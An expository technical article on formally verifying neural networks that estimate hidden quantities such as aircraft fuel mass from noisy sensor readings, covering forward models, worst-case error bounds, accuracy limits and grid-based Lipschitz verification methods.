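# Formal verification of neural networks that infer hidden state from noisy sensor readings

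## Inferring a hidden quantity from sensors, and what it means to verify the result

Formal verification of a neural network uses mathematical proof to show that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing can only sample that set. The networks discussed here use noisy sensor readings to estimate a quantity that no sensor measures directly, such as the position of a robot, the angle of a camera to a road or the mass of fuel in an aircraft's tank. An engineer who wants to rely on such a network needs to know the largest possible error in its estimate, and training does not provide that bound.

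### Fuel in a wing tank

The mass of fuel on board determines how much energy an aircraft has left. *Liquid gauging using sensor fusion and data fusion*, a United States patent (Hess, Walker and colleagues, 2000), explains that no direct mass sensor is available for a vehicle that moves as an aircraft does, so a gauge has to infer mass from other measurements. One common probe consists of concentric tubes standing in the fuel. The fuel level between the tubes sets their electrical capacitance, so the probe responds to the height of the fuel at that one spot (Rabelo, Walker and Zakrewski, *Liquid Gauging Apparatus Using a Time Delay Neural Network*, 2003). A pressure sensor low in the tank responds to the column of fuel above it. Calculating volume from height requires the shape of the tank and its angle, and multiplying the volume by the fuel's density gives the mass.

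The aircraft's angle greatly affects the readings. Di Marzo, Gonzatto Junior and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Behavior in Aircraft Fuel Gauge Readings*, simulated eight capacitance probes in a curved wing tank of about 4.52 cubic metres, at 961 combinations of pitch (nose up or down) and roll (one wing lower than the other), with 500 fuel levels for each. The readings run from 0 for a dry probe to 1 for a fully wet one. The probe nearest the bottom read 1 in around 60 per cent of cases, and the one at the top read 0 in about 60 per cent. In all those cases, the fuel level can change somewhat without changing the probe's reading. Pressure sensors have the same problem. According to another patent, *System and method for measuring liquid mass quantity*, a climb or an acceleration can send the fuel towards the trailing edge and tip of the wing and leave the sensors exposed. The wing also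 flexes in flight, which changes the shape of the tank.

Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, use a notation that fits all of this. The *hidden state* x lists the quantities that describe the system: for their fuel gauge, the fuel mass, roll, pitch and ambient air pressure. The *hidden quantity* z is the part of x that the gauge should report, here the mass. The readings are y, and ν (the Greek letter nu) stands for the random noise in them. The *forward model* is the function f that gives the readings for a known state and known noise:

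y = f(x, ν)

For one pressure sensor, their forward model is

p = max(h − s, 0) · ρa/c + P + ν

where h is the height of the fuel surface, s the height of the sensor, ρ the density of the fuel, a the acceleration, c a scaling factor and P the air pressure. The formula looks harmless because the tank's geometry sits inside h and s. Both depend on roll and pitch, and h depends on the volume of fuel as well. The "max" is the exposed sensor: once the surface drops below it, the reading is air pressure plus noise, whatever the mass.

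A simulator can easily run f forwards. The *inverse problem* is to work back from readings to the state that produced them. An *estimator* is any rule, from a printed chart to a neural network, that turns y into an estimate of z. f may have no exact inverse, because two different states can produce the same reading. Sidrane and colleagues therefore use the most probable z for a given y as the target their network should approximate.

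### Why use a network at all

In the version of the older method that Hess and colleagues describe, the gauge averages its temperature and acceleration readings, calculates the density and the height of the fuel surface, and looks up the volume in a table. Software builds the table from a computer model of the tank by slicing the model with a plane at different heights and different pitch and roll angles, and recording the volume for each slice. Hess and colleagues object that this method ignores uncertainty in the measurements, and that corrections for expected errors stop being accurate enough as conditions change.

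The same kind of model can generate training data for a network. One chooses an attitude, a temperature, a density and a volume, computes the readings that the sensors would give, perhaps adds random errors, and stores the readings and the true quantity as one training example. After training on enough examples, the network maps readings directly to fuel quantity without solving equations in flight. The network in the patent is tiny by present standards, with nineteen inputs, one hidden layer of forty units and a single output. Arcuri, Masciullo and Bertola (2023), in *Neural networks for the identification of degraded components*, used a similar method at the aircraft maker Leonardo, with data from flight records or a simulated tank, mainly to find faulty probes. When they scaled up one probe's signal from a test flight, the network's estimate of total fuel went down. They had expected this,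 because the relation between one probe's signal and the total mass is not one-to-one.

Bayesian sampling and filtering are two alternatives to the network. Bayesian sampling uses the forward model to estimate how probable each value of z is, given the readings. The exact calculation is often intractable for a nonlinear f, so a program draws random samples instead. In the comparison by Sidrane and colleagues, this was far slower than the network and sometimes missed the true value. A filter, such as the Kalman filter that Hess and colleagues run alongside their network, projects its estimate forward in time and corrects it with each new reading.

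The engineers disagree about filters. Sidrane and colleagues want each fuel estimate to be independent of earlier ones, so that past errors cannot carry over. Rabelo and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a single snapshot of readings does not determine the state when fuel sloshes or when a damped sensor lags behind a quick change, so they also give their network past readings. Both points seem right, and either choice has drawbacks. The gauge that Sidrane and colleagues verified uses a single snapshot, and its forward model does not include slosh.

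Verified error bounds exist for estimators with a memory. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) derives a limit below which the estimation error must eventually settle for learned observers, which track a moving system from its stream of readings. The tests cover two small textbook systems, the reverse Duffing and Van der Pol oscillators, and the Van der Pol oscillator is also tested with measurement noise at 1 per cent of the peak output. The paper leaves systems with more variables and systems under control to future work.

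### What a ReLU network computes

The fuel networks of Hess and Arcuri pass their sums through a smooth S-shaped function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, concentrate on a simpler unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if that is positive and zero if it is not. A *ReLU network* is a stack of layers of such units, usually with a plain weighted sum at the end. (The "max" in the pressure formula has exactly the same kink: a submerged sensor is a unit that is on, an exposed sensor a unit that is off.)

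For any fixed pattern of which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. The network is therefore made of linear pieces that join at their edges, and ordinary linear algebra gives exact answers on each piece. The difficulty is the number of pieces. A network of 100 units has 2^100 conceivable on-off patterns, or about 10^30. Far fewer can actually occur, but a verifier needs a way to rule out the rest in bulk.

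### The worst error over a stated set

For an estimator NN, the verification question is how large the following quantity can be:

maximum of |z − NN(f(x, ν))| over all x in X and all ν in N

Here X is a set of states that somebody must specify, such as every fuel mass from empty to full with roll and pitch within given limits. N is a set of noise values. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so N must leave out values beyond some limit, such as three standard deviations either side of zero, and the result covers only noise within that limit. The estimate is compared with the *true* z, so even an estimator that always returned the most probable value would have an error whenever two states can give the same reading.

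Testing gives a lower bound on this maximum, and verification gives an upper bound. Suppose a tank holds 2,000 kg, and in one simulator run, with a particular state and noise, the network's estimate is wrong by 40 kg. The worst error is then at least 40 kg. Ten million more runs may raise this bound, but they cannot show that no larger error exists. If a verifier proves that no state in X with noise in N leads to an error over 60 kg, then 60 kg is an upper bound, or *verified bound*. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), which applies the method to a network that steers a car, describes such a bound as the most the network could output on any image in a declared set. The literature often calls a network "certified" to mean only that its bound falls below a required threshold.

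With a lower bound of 40 kg and an upper bound of 60 kg, a requirement of 70 kg is met, a requirement of 30 kg is broken, and a requirement of 50 kg is undecided. Two terms describe how a verifier handles these outcomes. Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness tends to require more computing time, and many methods give it up for speed.

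In the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong result loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that shows it, which the organisers check by running the network. No such quick check exists for a proof. One entrant, PyRAT, is claimed to be sound and, for ReLU networks, complete given enough time. Because every competition problem has a time limit, this completeness does not guarantee that PyRAT will reach an answer in the competition.

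A complete verifier of ReLU networks is still not enough for a fuel gauge, because f contains sines, cosines and products of variables. Sidrane and colleagues replace f with an *overapproximation*, a simpler model that allows everything f allows and possibly more. An upper bound on the error under this model also holds for f, since a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. But a counterexample may not be real, because it may use a reading that no real tank produces. To check, one can run its state through the true f and compute the resulting error.

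Verifiers can be unsound because they usually reason about a network in exact arithmetic, while the network on board rounds every number to a fixed precision, in an order that depends on the hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct bound for the exact network need not bound the rounded one. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A fuel gauge's designers would have no reason to build such a network, so the practical threat looks remote for an honestly trained one. But "proven" in this field usually means proven up to rounding, even when that qualification is unstated.

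### A gauge that always reads half full

Much of the work on verifying networks concerns robustness, which is easy to confuse with correctness. An estimator is *robust* if small changes in the reading cause only small changes in its estimate, and *correct* to within a tolerance if its estimate lies within that distance of the true value. If the gauge on the 2,000 kg tank were stuck at 1,000 kg, disturbing the readings would never change its estimate, so it would pass any robustness test. But it would be wrong by 1,000 kg when the tank was empty.

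A classifier can be robust everywhere only if it gives every input the same label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) contains a short proof. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, the label must switch somewhere on the way from one to the other, and next to that point an arbitrarily small change flips the answer. This argument doesn't apply to a gauge with a continuous scale, because its output can change gradually from empty to full, though the output must still vary with the input for the gauge to measure anything.

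Robustness became the standard property to verify partly because it needs little information. The user takes a data point with a known label and checks whether the network's answer stays the same for every input in a small ball around that point. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, object that the right answer is known only at the centre of the ball. The user has to assume that it is the same everywhere else in the ball. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels, but it fails for a fuel gauge, because slightly different pressures may well mean a slightly different mass of fuel, which the gauge should report.

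### Which readings can occur

A ball around a data point also has the wrong shape to represent the readings that can occur. Suppose a tank always sits level and has two probes at the same height, each reading between 0 and 1 with noise of at most 0.01. The two readings then differ by at most 0.02, so all possible pairs lie in a thin strip along the diagonal of a square. If each number in the recorded reading (0.5, 0.5) is allowed to vary by 0.1, about four fifths of the resulting box consists of pairs, such as (0.6, 0.4), that this tank cannot produce. A verifier that searches the box may report a large error at one of these impossible readings. The box also leaves out (0.9, 0.9), an ordinary reading from a nearly full tank.

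Adding more boxes does not solve this by itself. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls the usual practice "data as specification" and reports that, in experiments on classifiers, the verifiable regions around reference inputs were too small to contain the test set inputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) instead specifies properties over the whole input space, but for a fuel gauge, most of that space consists of combinations of pressures and accelerations that no tank produces.

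The engineer wants the set of readings that some state in X, with some noise in N, would produce. Yang and Rinard call this the feasible input space and point out that in general nobody can compute or represent it directly. With more sensors, the strip along the diagonal becomes a curved sheet in a space of many dimensions, thickened by noise and bent wherever a probe runs dry. Only the forward model defines this sheet. Several states can lead to the same reading, so a reading may have more than one true value. Yang and Rinard therefore define the error at a reading as the largest error over all the true values compatible with it.

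Maximizing over x and ν avoids having to describe the sheet. The search runs over states and noise, whose limits are easy to write down, and f gives the reading and the corresponding true value for each combination. Because f is part of the theorem, the verified bound does not apply to a reading from the real tank that f cannot produce for any x in X and ν in N. This can happen if a probe has failed or the fuel is denser than the model assumes.

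## The limit on any estimator's accuracy

Suppose a tank can produce the same readings with 500 kg of fuel as with 600 kg, because of noise or because the aircraft sits at a different angle. An estimator receives only the readings, so it must give the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 500 kg would be wrong by 100 kg if the tank held 600 kg. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 550 kg, which is wrong by 50 kg either way. More training data or a larger network could not reduce the worst-case error below 50 kg.

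The general argument is short. Let two states with hidden quantities z₁ and z₂ produce the same reading, and let e be the estimate for that reading. Then

|z₁ − e| + |z₂ − e| ≥ |z₁ − z₂|

so at least one of the two errors on the left is |z₁ − z₂|/2 or more. The same holds for every pair of states that can share a reading. The worst-case error of any estimator is therefore at least half the largest difference in z within such a pair.

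An estimator can also reach this value. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, define the *feasible set* of a reading y as all the states that could have produced it:

F(y) = all x in X such that f(x, ν) = y for some ν in N

Let z_min(y) and z_max(y) be the smallest and largest hidden quantities in that set. An estimator that always returns the midpoint between them is never wrong by more than half the gap. The smallest worst-case error that any estimator could achieve, or *accuracy limit*, is therefore

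½ · maximum over all y of [z_max(y) − z_min(y)]

The literature on optimal recovery calls it the *radius of information*.

The midpoint argument applies only when z is a single number. For example, z might instead be a position on a floor, with three possible positions that form a triangle with sides of 1 m. Half the largest distance between them is 0.5 m, but no point lies within 0.5 m of all three corners. The best estimate is the centre, about 0.58 m from each corner. Half the largest distance is still a lower bound, but the true limit can be somewhat higher.

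### A tank that widens towards the top

For example, a sensor in a level fuel tank measures the height of the surface to within 5 mm. The fuel has a density of 800 kg/m³, and its surface area is 2 m² low in the tank and 6 m² higher up. Two fuel levels 10 mm apart can give the same reading if the sensor reads 5 mm too high for the lower level and 5 mm too low for the higher one. An estimator that receives only this reading must give the same mass for both levels, so its error for at least one of them is half the difference in mass or more. Low in the tank, a layer 10 mm thick has a mass of 800 × 0.01 × 2 = 16 kg, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 8 kg. Higher up, a layer of the same thickness has a mass of 48 kg, and the limit is 24 kg.

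The limit for the whole tank is the larger number, 24 kg, although a good gauge could be three times as accurate when little fuel remains. Neither a single limit for the whole tank nor a single verified bound shows how the achievable accuracy varies with the fuel level.

A second sensor of the same kind at the same spot would not lower the limit. Averaging independent readings reduces the typical error, but a noise box allows both sensors to read 5 mm too high at once.

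Suppose a pressure sensor 0.1 m above the floor replaces the height sensor, and its gauge corrects for air pressure exactly. Every fuel level below the sensor then gives the same reading, because the "max" in the pressure formula is zero. That reading is consistent with any fuel mass from 0 to 800 × 0.1 × 2 = 160 kg, so the limit is 80 kg even if the sensor has no noise. With noise equivalent to 5 mm of fuel either way, the limit rises to 88 kg, because a level 10 mm above the sensor can then give the same reading as an empty tank.

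To keep its worst-case error to 80 kg, the gauge would have to show 80 kg whenever the sensor was exposed, even when the tank was empty, which no pilot would want. A gauge that showed zero instead would never overstate the fuel in this layer, but its error could reach 160 kg. Worst-case absolute error gives overstating and understating the fuel equal weight, which is a weakness of the measure for this use. Moving the sensor down is the better remedy.

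### Sloshing fuel

These figures assume the fuel is still. Motion adds states to the feasible set, which is why Rabelo and colleagues do not rely on a single snapshot in their time-delay patent. If a wave can raise or lower the surface at the height sensor by up to 30 mm without changing the mass, the reading can differ from the average level by up to 35 mm. The limit low in the tank then rises from 8 kg to 800 × 0.035 × 2 = 56 kg.

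Past readings can restore most of the lost accuracy. If the wave is regular and the gauge takes two readings half a period apart, the wave raises one by as much as it lowers the other. Their average is within 5 mm of the true level, and the limit is 8 kg again. This works only if the period is known and the mass hardly changes between the readings. More generally, an additional reading can only rule out states, so past readings never make the limit worse for a given set of possible motions.

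Past readings make the network harder to build. With N sensor values and M past instants, the network has up to N × (M + 1) inputs, so the nineteen inputs of the older patent would become 95 with four past instants. Rabelo and colleagues warn that the training set must be much larger, because it has to cover how readings change over time as well as their values. The designer also has to choose how far back to go. The total delay should be long enough to capture the slowest relevant motion, but short enough that the oldest readings still carry useful information about the present state.

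The simulator also needs a model of how the state changes over time. The simplest one in the patent is a random walk, which adds a random step to the state at each instant. If the state consists only of attitude, mass, density and temperature, a random walk contains no waves, so a network trained on it has no examples from which to learn the cancellation described above. The patent also allows richer models that include rates of change. Each past instant adds its own noise variables to the verification problem, and the proof covers only the motions that the chosen model permits.

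### Optimal recovery and set-membership estimation

The theory of the accuracy limit dates back at least to the 1970s, when the mathematicians Micchelli and Rivlin studied *optimal recovery*, the problem of estimating a quantity as well as possible from limited and inaccurate measurements of an object that belongs to a known set. *Computing a Quantity of Interest from Observational Data* (DeVore, Foucart and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between approximating the whole object and estimating one quantity of interest, such as its average. A fuel gauge has the easier task of estimating one quantity, the fuel mass. Two states with different roll angles can produce the same reading without making the mass estimate less accurate, provided that the mass is the same in both.

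Micchelli and Rivlin found a simple formula for the limit in a special case. The readings, apart from noise, and the quantity of interest must both depend linearly on the object, and the set of possible objects must be convex and symmetric about zero. If two objects can share a reading, half their difference is also in the set, and noise alone could account for its readings. The limit is therefore the largest value of the quantity for any object that the sensors cannot distinguish from zero. When the quantity is a single number, some linear estimator achieves this limit, so a neural network could not have a smaller worst-case error.

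*Radius of Information for Two Intersected Centered Hyperellipsoids* (Foucart and Liao, 2024) extends such results to the overlap of two ellipsoids centred at zero. It proves that a linear method is still optimal there and shows how to compute the method's parameters in advance. The tank does not fit this theory, because whether a difference can be detected depends on the state. The sensor 0.1 m above the floor cannot detect a layer of fuel below it, but it easily detects an equal layer higher up. One therefore has to search over pairs of states.

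*Set-membership estimation*, a closely related engineering theory, treats noise as unknown but bounded and assigns no probabilities to its values. *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty* (Milanese and Vicino, 1991) traces the approach to the late 1960s and concentrates on bounding each noise component separately, so that the possible noise values form a box. *Estimation theory for nonlinear models and set membership uncertainty* (Milanese and Vicino, 1991) constructs a box around all values of the unknowns consistent with the measurements and uses its centre as the estimate. The sides of the box give the range of each unknown. A gauge built this way would report an interval with every estimate, and half the width of the widest interval would be the accuracy limit, but the gauge would have to solve an optimisation problem for each reading.

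An error bound can be loose even when the estimate is good. Taragna's lecture slides, *Set Membership Estimation Theory*, give the example of a sensor whose voltage rises almost linearly with position, using position measurements with errors of at most 0.5 mm. Standard least squares estimated the sensitivity at 549.6 volts per metre, and applying the 0.5 mm bound to the least-squares formula put the true value between 515.7 and 588.4. But only values between 541.0 and 558.4 fitted every measurement. That interval is about a quarter as wide, with the estimate almost exactly in the middle, so the estimate was close to the best possible and the wider interval greatly overstated its possible error.

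### Computing the limit with two copies of the model

For a gauge with many sensors and a curved tank, a computer has to find the limit. The definition translates directly into an optimisation problem with two copies of the forward model:

maximise z − z′ subject to f(x, ν) = f(x′, ν′), with x and x′ in X, and ν and ν′ in N

The accuracy limit is half the maximum. The problem does not involve a network, so an engineer could solve it before training one. Sidrane and colleagues already encode an overapproximation of f as constraints in a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One could write those constraints twice and require both copies to produce the same reading.

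The overapproximation may allow pairs of states that could not really share a reading, so half the maximum could be higher than the true limit. To prove that no estimator can do better than 20 kg, for example, one needs two states 40 kg apart that can really share a reading. The solver's answer is a good candidate. One can run both states through the true f without noise and check whether the permitted noise could close the gap between the readings. For the height sensor above, the two heights must differ by no more than 10 mm.

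Iagaru and colleagues use sampling instead. Their algorithm takes a list of states and a list of readings, marks which states could have produced each reading, and finds the largest distance between two states marked for the same reading. Both states in each pair could have produced the reading, so the result can't exceed the true value. They prove that it approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, under certain conditions on how the samples are drawn. They developed the method for images, including accelerated MRI scans and satellite pictures, where no formula describes the set of realistic images. The method should be easier to apply to a fuel gauge with only a few state variables, though random samples could still miss a rare combination of extreme angles.

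### What a verified bound means next to the limit

It is hard to judge a network's quality from a verified bound of 60 kg alone. In the earlier example of a 2,000 kg tank, the network's worst error lay between 40 kg and 60 kg. If the accuracy limit for that tank is 38 kg, the network may be nearly as accurate as any estimator can be, and further training is mostly wasted. If the limit is 5 kg, the network's worst error is at least eight times as large as it needs to be.

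An engineer can also use the limit to tell when a requirement is impossible. If the limit is 38 kg, no network can meet a requirement of 30 kg, and a failed verification would not reveal that the sensors were the cause. To meet the requirement, the engineer would have to improve the sensors, use past readings or restrict the set of states. Iagaru and colleagues similarly conclude that in imaging, reducing the unavoidable error requires changing the forward problem.

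An error of more than twice the limit shows that the network has returned a value the reading rules out. The values that a reading y allows all lie between z_min(y) and z_max(y), which are at most twice the limit apart, so an estimate in that range cannot be off by more than that. For example, if the limit is 5 kg and a simulator run shows an error of 40 kg, the network has returned a mass for which no state in X could have produced the reading. A verified error bound above 10 kg would not prove this, because the bound might be loose.

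A network whose worst error is somewhat above the limit may still be well trained. Sidrane and colleagues aim for the most probable value, which need not be the midpoint. If about 150 kg nearly always remains when a pressure sensor is exposed, an estimate of 150 kg will usually be close, but it will be wrong by 150 kg when the tank is empty. The midpoint estimate of 80 kg would be wrong by only 80 kg when the tank is empty, but by about 70 kg most of the time.

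### Accuracy against stability

Trying to beat the limit on particular examples can make an estimator unstable. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling and colleagues, analyses this for learned methods that reconstruct images. Suppose that two states have hidden quantities a distance D apart, that their noise-free readings differ by only a small amount δ, and that the estimator is accurate to within η on both. Its two estimates must then differ by at least D − 2η. Between those readings, the estimate changes at an average rate of at least

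(D − 2η)/δ

which is very large when δ is small.

Suppose that the training examples for the tank with the pressure sensor 0.1 m above the floor include two without noise, one with the tank empty and one with fuel 1 mm above the sensor, or 161.6 kg. If a network estimates both masses to within 10 kg, its estimate must rise by at least 141.6 kg as the reading rises by the equivalent of 1 mm of fuel. Above the sensor, the true mass rises by only 1.6 kg per millimetre. A sensor error of that 1 mm could therefore move the gauge by well over 100 kg, even though the network is accurate on both training examples.

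Accuracy on one state can also cause an error on another. If the gauge shows at most 10 kg for an empty tank, it also shows at most 10 kg when the fuel stands at 90 mm, just below the sensor, although the true mass is then 144 kg. In imaging, this kind of error is called a *hallucination*, a realistic detail that is absent from the real object. Iagaru and colleagues prove that when a reading has several possible explanations, any estimator that gives a single answer consistent with the reading will hallucinate for at least one of them, with an error up to about half the distance between the furthest two. Very stable estimators have the same problem, so adding noise to the training inputs does not prevent it. In a clinical study of accelerated MRI they cite, image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, yet new artifacts appeared in 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences.

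For a gauge, the error bound defined earlier covers both kinds of failure, because the maximum is taken over noise as well as states. If sensor noise within N can make the estimate jump by 140 kg while the true mass stays the same, the error must be at least 70 kg on one side of the jump, so no sound verifier can prove a smaller bound. A test set of noise-free readings could miss the jump.

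## Grids and random samples: the aircraft fuel gauge studies of 1999 to 2004

Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aerospace company Goodrich in Vermont, helped design both neural fuel gauges described earlier, the single-snapshot version with Hess and colleagues and the time-delay version with Rabelo and colleagues. Flight software needs approval before an aircraft can use it. Zakrzewski (2001) notes in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* that a reputation for unpredictability had held neural networks back in safety-critical applications. Between 1999 and 2004 he worked out two ways to check a trained network. The first tests the network on a grid of points and proves a bound on its error everywhere in between. The second tests it at random points and gives a statistical guarantee.

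### A trained network as a lookup table

In his patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, filed in December 1999 and granted in October 2002, Zakrzewski attributes neural networks' reputation for unpredictability to a confusion between training and use. The outcome of training can be hard to predict, but once training has fixed the weights, the same inputs always give the same output. A verifier can therefore ignore how the weights were learned. The argument applies only to *static* networks, whose output depends on the current inputs alone, and not to networks that keep learning in flight or take their own past outputs as inputs.

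The aircraft industry already accepted lookup tables that interpolate between stored values, like those in older fuel gauges. Zakrzewski first considers a network that replaces such a table, for example one that gives the fuel quantity from three numbers describing the plane of the fuel surface. With 21 entries per axis, the table holds 21³ = 9,261 values. A network with three inputs and forty hidden units needs 201 weights and constants. Both are fixed functions that do simple arithmetic with stored numbers, so Zakrzewski concludes that if the table can be certified, the network should be too.

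The one important difference he identifies is that an inspector can find the table's largest and smallest possible outputs by looking through its entries, because an interpolated value never lies outside the range of the entries at the corners of its cell. A network's range is harder to determine from its weights, and its output can spike between two neighbouring points even if it is correct at both.

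Ordinary testing also leaves gaps between the points it checks. The NASA report *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) recommends comparing a trained network's outputs with the desired values to find the minimum, maximum and average error, and checking points between the original data points for unexpected jumps. The extra points make the gaps smaller, but a proof also needs a limit on what the network can do inside them.

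### How fast a network's output can change

A *Lipschitz constant* provides that limit. A number K is a Lipschitz constant of a function g if

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ K · ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The output can then never change faster than K per unit of distance. Any number larger than K also satisfies the definition, so a verifier can use a value that is too high. The proof stays valid, but the error bound becomes looser.

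For a network with one hidden layer, Zakrzewski derives a constant directly from the weights:

K = s · (|w₁|·‖v₁‖ + |w₂|·‖v₂‖ + … + |wₚ|·‖vₚ‖)

Here p is the number of hidden units, wₖ is the output's weight on unit k, and ‖vₖ‖ is the length of unit k's input weight vector. The factor s is the steepest slope of the units' activation function. It is 1/4 for the logistic function and 1 for the hyperbolic tangent, and it would also be 1 for a ReLU.

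Each term is the fastest rate at which one unit can change the output, and the formula adds these rates as if all units changed the output in the same direction at once. Suppose two hyperbolic tangent units share a single input, with input weights of 1, no added constants, and output weights of 3 and −3. They cancel, so the output never changes, but the formula gives K = 6. Zakrzewski also derives formulas from the norms of the weight matrices and recommends computing all of them and using the lowest result.

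A constant that holds only in a small region can be much lower. If the inputs stay within a narrow range, most S-shaped units are not at the steepest part of their curves, so a smaller number can replace s for each unit. This would help with the earlier tank, whose surface area grows from 2 m² at the bottom to 6 m² at the top. Near the top, the mass rises by 4.8 kg per millimetre of fuel, and an accurate network's output must rise about as fast. A single constant for the whole tank would also allow that rate near the bottom, where the mass rises by only 1.6 kg per millimetre.

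### Two cones between two test points

Suppose a level tank has vertical walls and a surface area of 2 m², so the fuel's mass rises by 1.6 kg per millimetre of height. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 2.4 kg per millimetre estimates the mass from the exact height of the fuel. Tests show that its estimate is 4 kg too high at 200 mm and 6 kg too high at 210 mm. How large could the error be between those heights?

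The error is the difference between the estimate and the true mass, so it can change by at most 2.4 + 1.6 = 4 kg per millimetre. At t millimetres above the first test point, the error must lie between 4 − 4t and 4 + 4t kg. On a graph, these two lines form a cone that opens to the right. The second test point gives a cone that opens to the left, between 6 − 4(10 − t) and 6 + 4(10 − t) kg.

The error has to lie inside both cones. Their upper edges cross at 25 kg, when t = 5.25, and their lower edges cross at −15 kg, when t = 4.75. The error therefore stays between −15 kg and 25 kg throughout the interval from one test point to the other. The first cone alone would allow an error of 44 kg at the far end of that interval.

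In general, if the errors at the two ends are e₁ and e₂ and the points are a distance Δ apart, the error in between lies within

(e₁ + e₂)/2 ± K·Δ/2

The verifier repeats this calculation for every interval, and the largest possible error in any of them is the verified bound for the whole tank. If the bound is too loose, a finer grid can tighten it. Testing every millimetre would reduce the margin K·Δ/2 from 20 kg to 2 kg but require ten times as many tests.

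With more than one input, the intervals become rectangular cells. A cell in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and the verifier averages over all of them. The formula replaces Δ/2 with the average distance from one corner to all the corners, including the zero distance to itself. In five dimensions with equal steps, this average is about 1.52 steps instead of half a step, so the same spacing and K give a margin about three times as wide.

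The cones are pessimistic because they allow the error to climb at 4 kg per millimetre, when it rose by only 2 kg over the whole interval. Zakrzewski uses them to bound the network's output. For its error he derives a sharper formula, which uses the slope of the error at each corner and a limit on how fast that slope can change. Suppose the slope is 0.2 kg per millimetre at both test points and can change by at most 0.05 kg per millimetre for each millimetre of height. The upper bound is then

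5 + 0.2 × 5 + ¼ × 0.05 × 10² = 7.25 kg

instead of 25 kg. This version needs a smooth network. The slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no limit on its rate of change exists, and only the cones would work.

### From a table to an estimator

Unlike a network that replaces a table, a fuel gauge with noisy sensors does not have a known correct output for every input. *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extends the grid method to this case, which the patent had already described in detail.

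Since the possible readings do not fill a box, Zakrzewski places the grid over states instead. In his example, the state consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. These can vary independently, so their possible values do form a box. For each grid point, the simulator calculates the true fuel mass and the readings without noise, and the network turns those readings into an estimate. In the notation used earlier, the verifier studies the combined function

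F(x) = NN(f(x, 0))

which goes directly from the state to the estimate. A Lipschitz constant of F is the product of one for the network and one for the sensor model. If a reading changes by at most 2 units per degree of roll and the estimate by at most 3 kg per unit of reading, the estimate changes by at most 6 kg per degree. The verifier can then bound the difference between F(x) and the true mass cell by cell, as before.

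A separate term covers the noise. Zakrzewski assumes that noise is added to the readings, so that f(x, ν) = f(x, 0) + ν. The error then satisfies

|NN(f(x, 0) + ν) − z| ≤ |F(x) − z| + K·‖ν‖

where K is the network's own Lipschitz constant. The first term on the right is the error without noise, which the grid bounds. The second is the most that noise can move the estimate, and the verifier uses the largest value of ‖ν‖ in the noise box.

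Suppose the height sensor in the example has an error of up to 5 mm, and the bound for the worst cell is 7.25 kg. At 2.4 kg per millimetre, the noise adds 12 kg, for a total of 19.25 kg. The accuracy limit for this tank is 8 kg, the same as for the lower part of the earlier tank. As Zakrzewski points out, a finer grid could reduce the 7.25 kg but not the 12 kg. Part of that 12 kg comes from the method, since the estimate rises by only about 1.8 kg per millimetre between the two test points, and a 5 mm error would therefore move it by about 9 kg.

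The noise term can be even looser with several sensors. If four sensors can each be wrong by up to 5 mm, the largest ‖ν‖ is 10 mm, because ‖ν‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. A network that ignored three of the sensors would be affected by at most 5 mm of noise, but the formula would still allow for 10 mm.

This formula gives an unstable network a very large error bound. The network in the earlier example, whose output had to rise by 141.6 kg within 1 mm, has a Lipschitz constant of at least 141.6 kg per millimetre. With 5 mm of noise, using a single constant for the whole network would add at least 708 kg to the bound. This overstates the real error, but it would keep such a network from passing.

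The patent represents both the sensor model and the true mass as interpolated lookup tables. This makes their slopes easy to calculate, but the proof applies to the tables and not to the formulas behind them. Suppose a pressure sensor sits 100 mm above the floor and the table has entries for fuel heights of 95 mm and 105 mm, which correspond to 0 and 5 mm of fuel above the sensor. Interpolation gives 2.5 mm at 100 mm, where the correct value is 0. Zakrzewski warns that the bounds hold only relative to the simulation model, and suggests widening the noise limits to cover such differences. He also assumes exact arithmetic, and expects rounding to be a minor issue.

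### The cost of a grid

A grid with N equal intervals on each of n axes has (N + 1)ⁿ points, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of axes. Zakrzewski (2004), in the European patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculates the testing time for 20 intervals per axis. He assumes that a 2 GHz processor needs 100 cycles per test and can therefore run 20 million tests a second.

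| State variables | Grid points | Time at 20 million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

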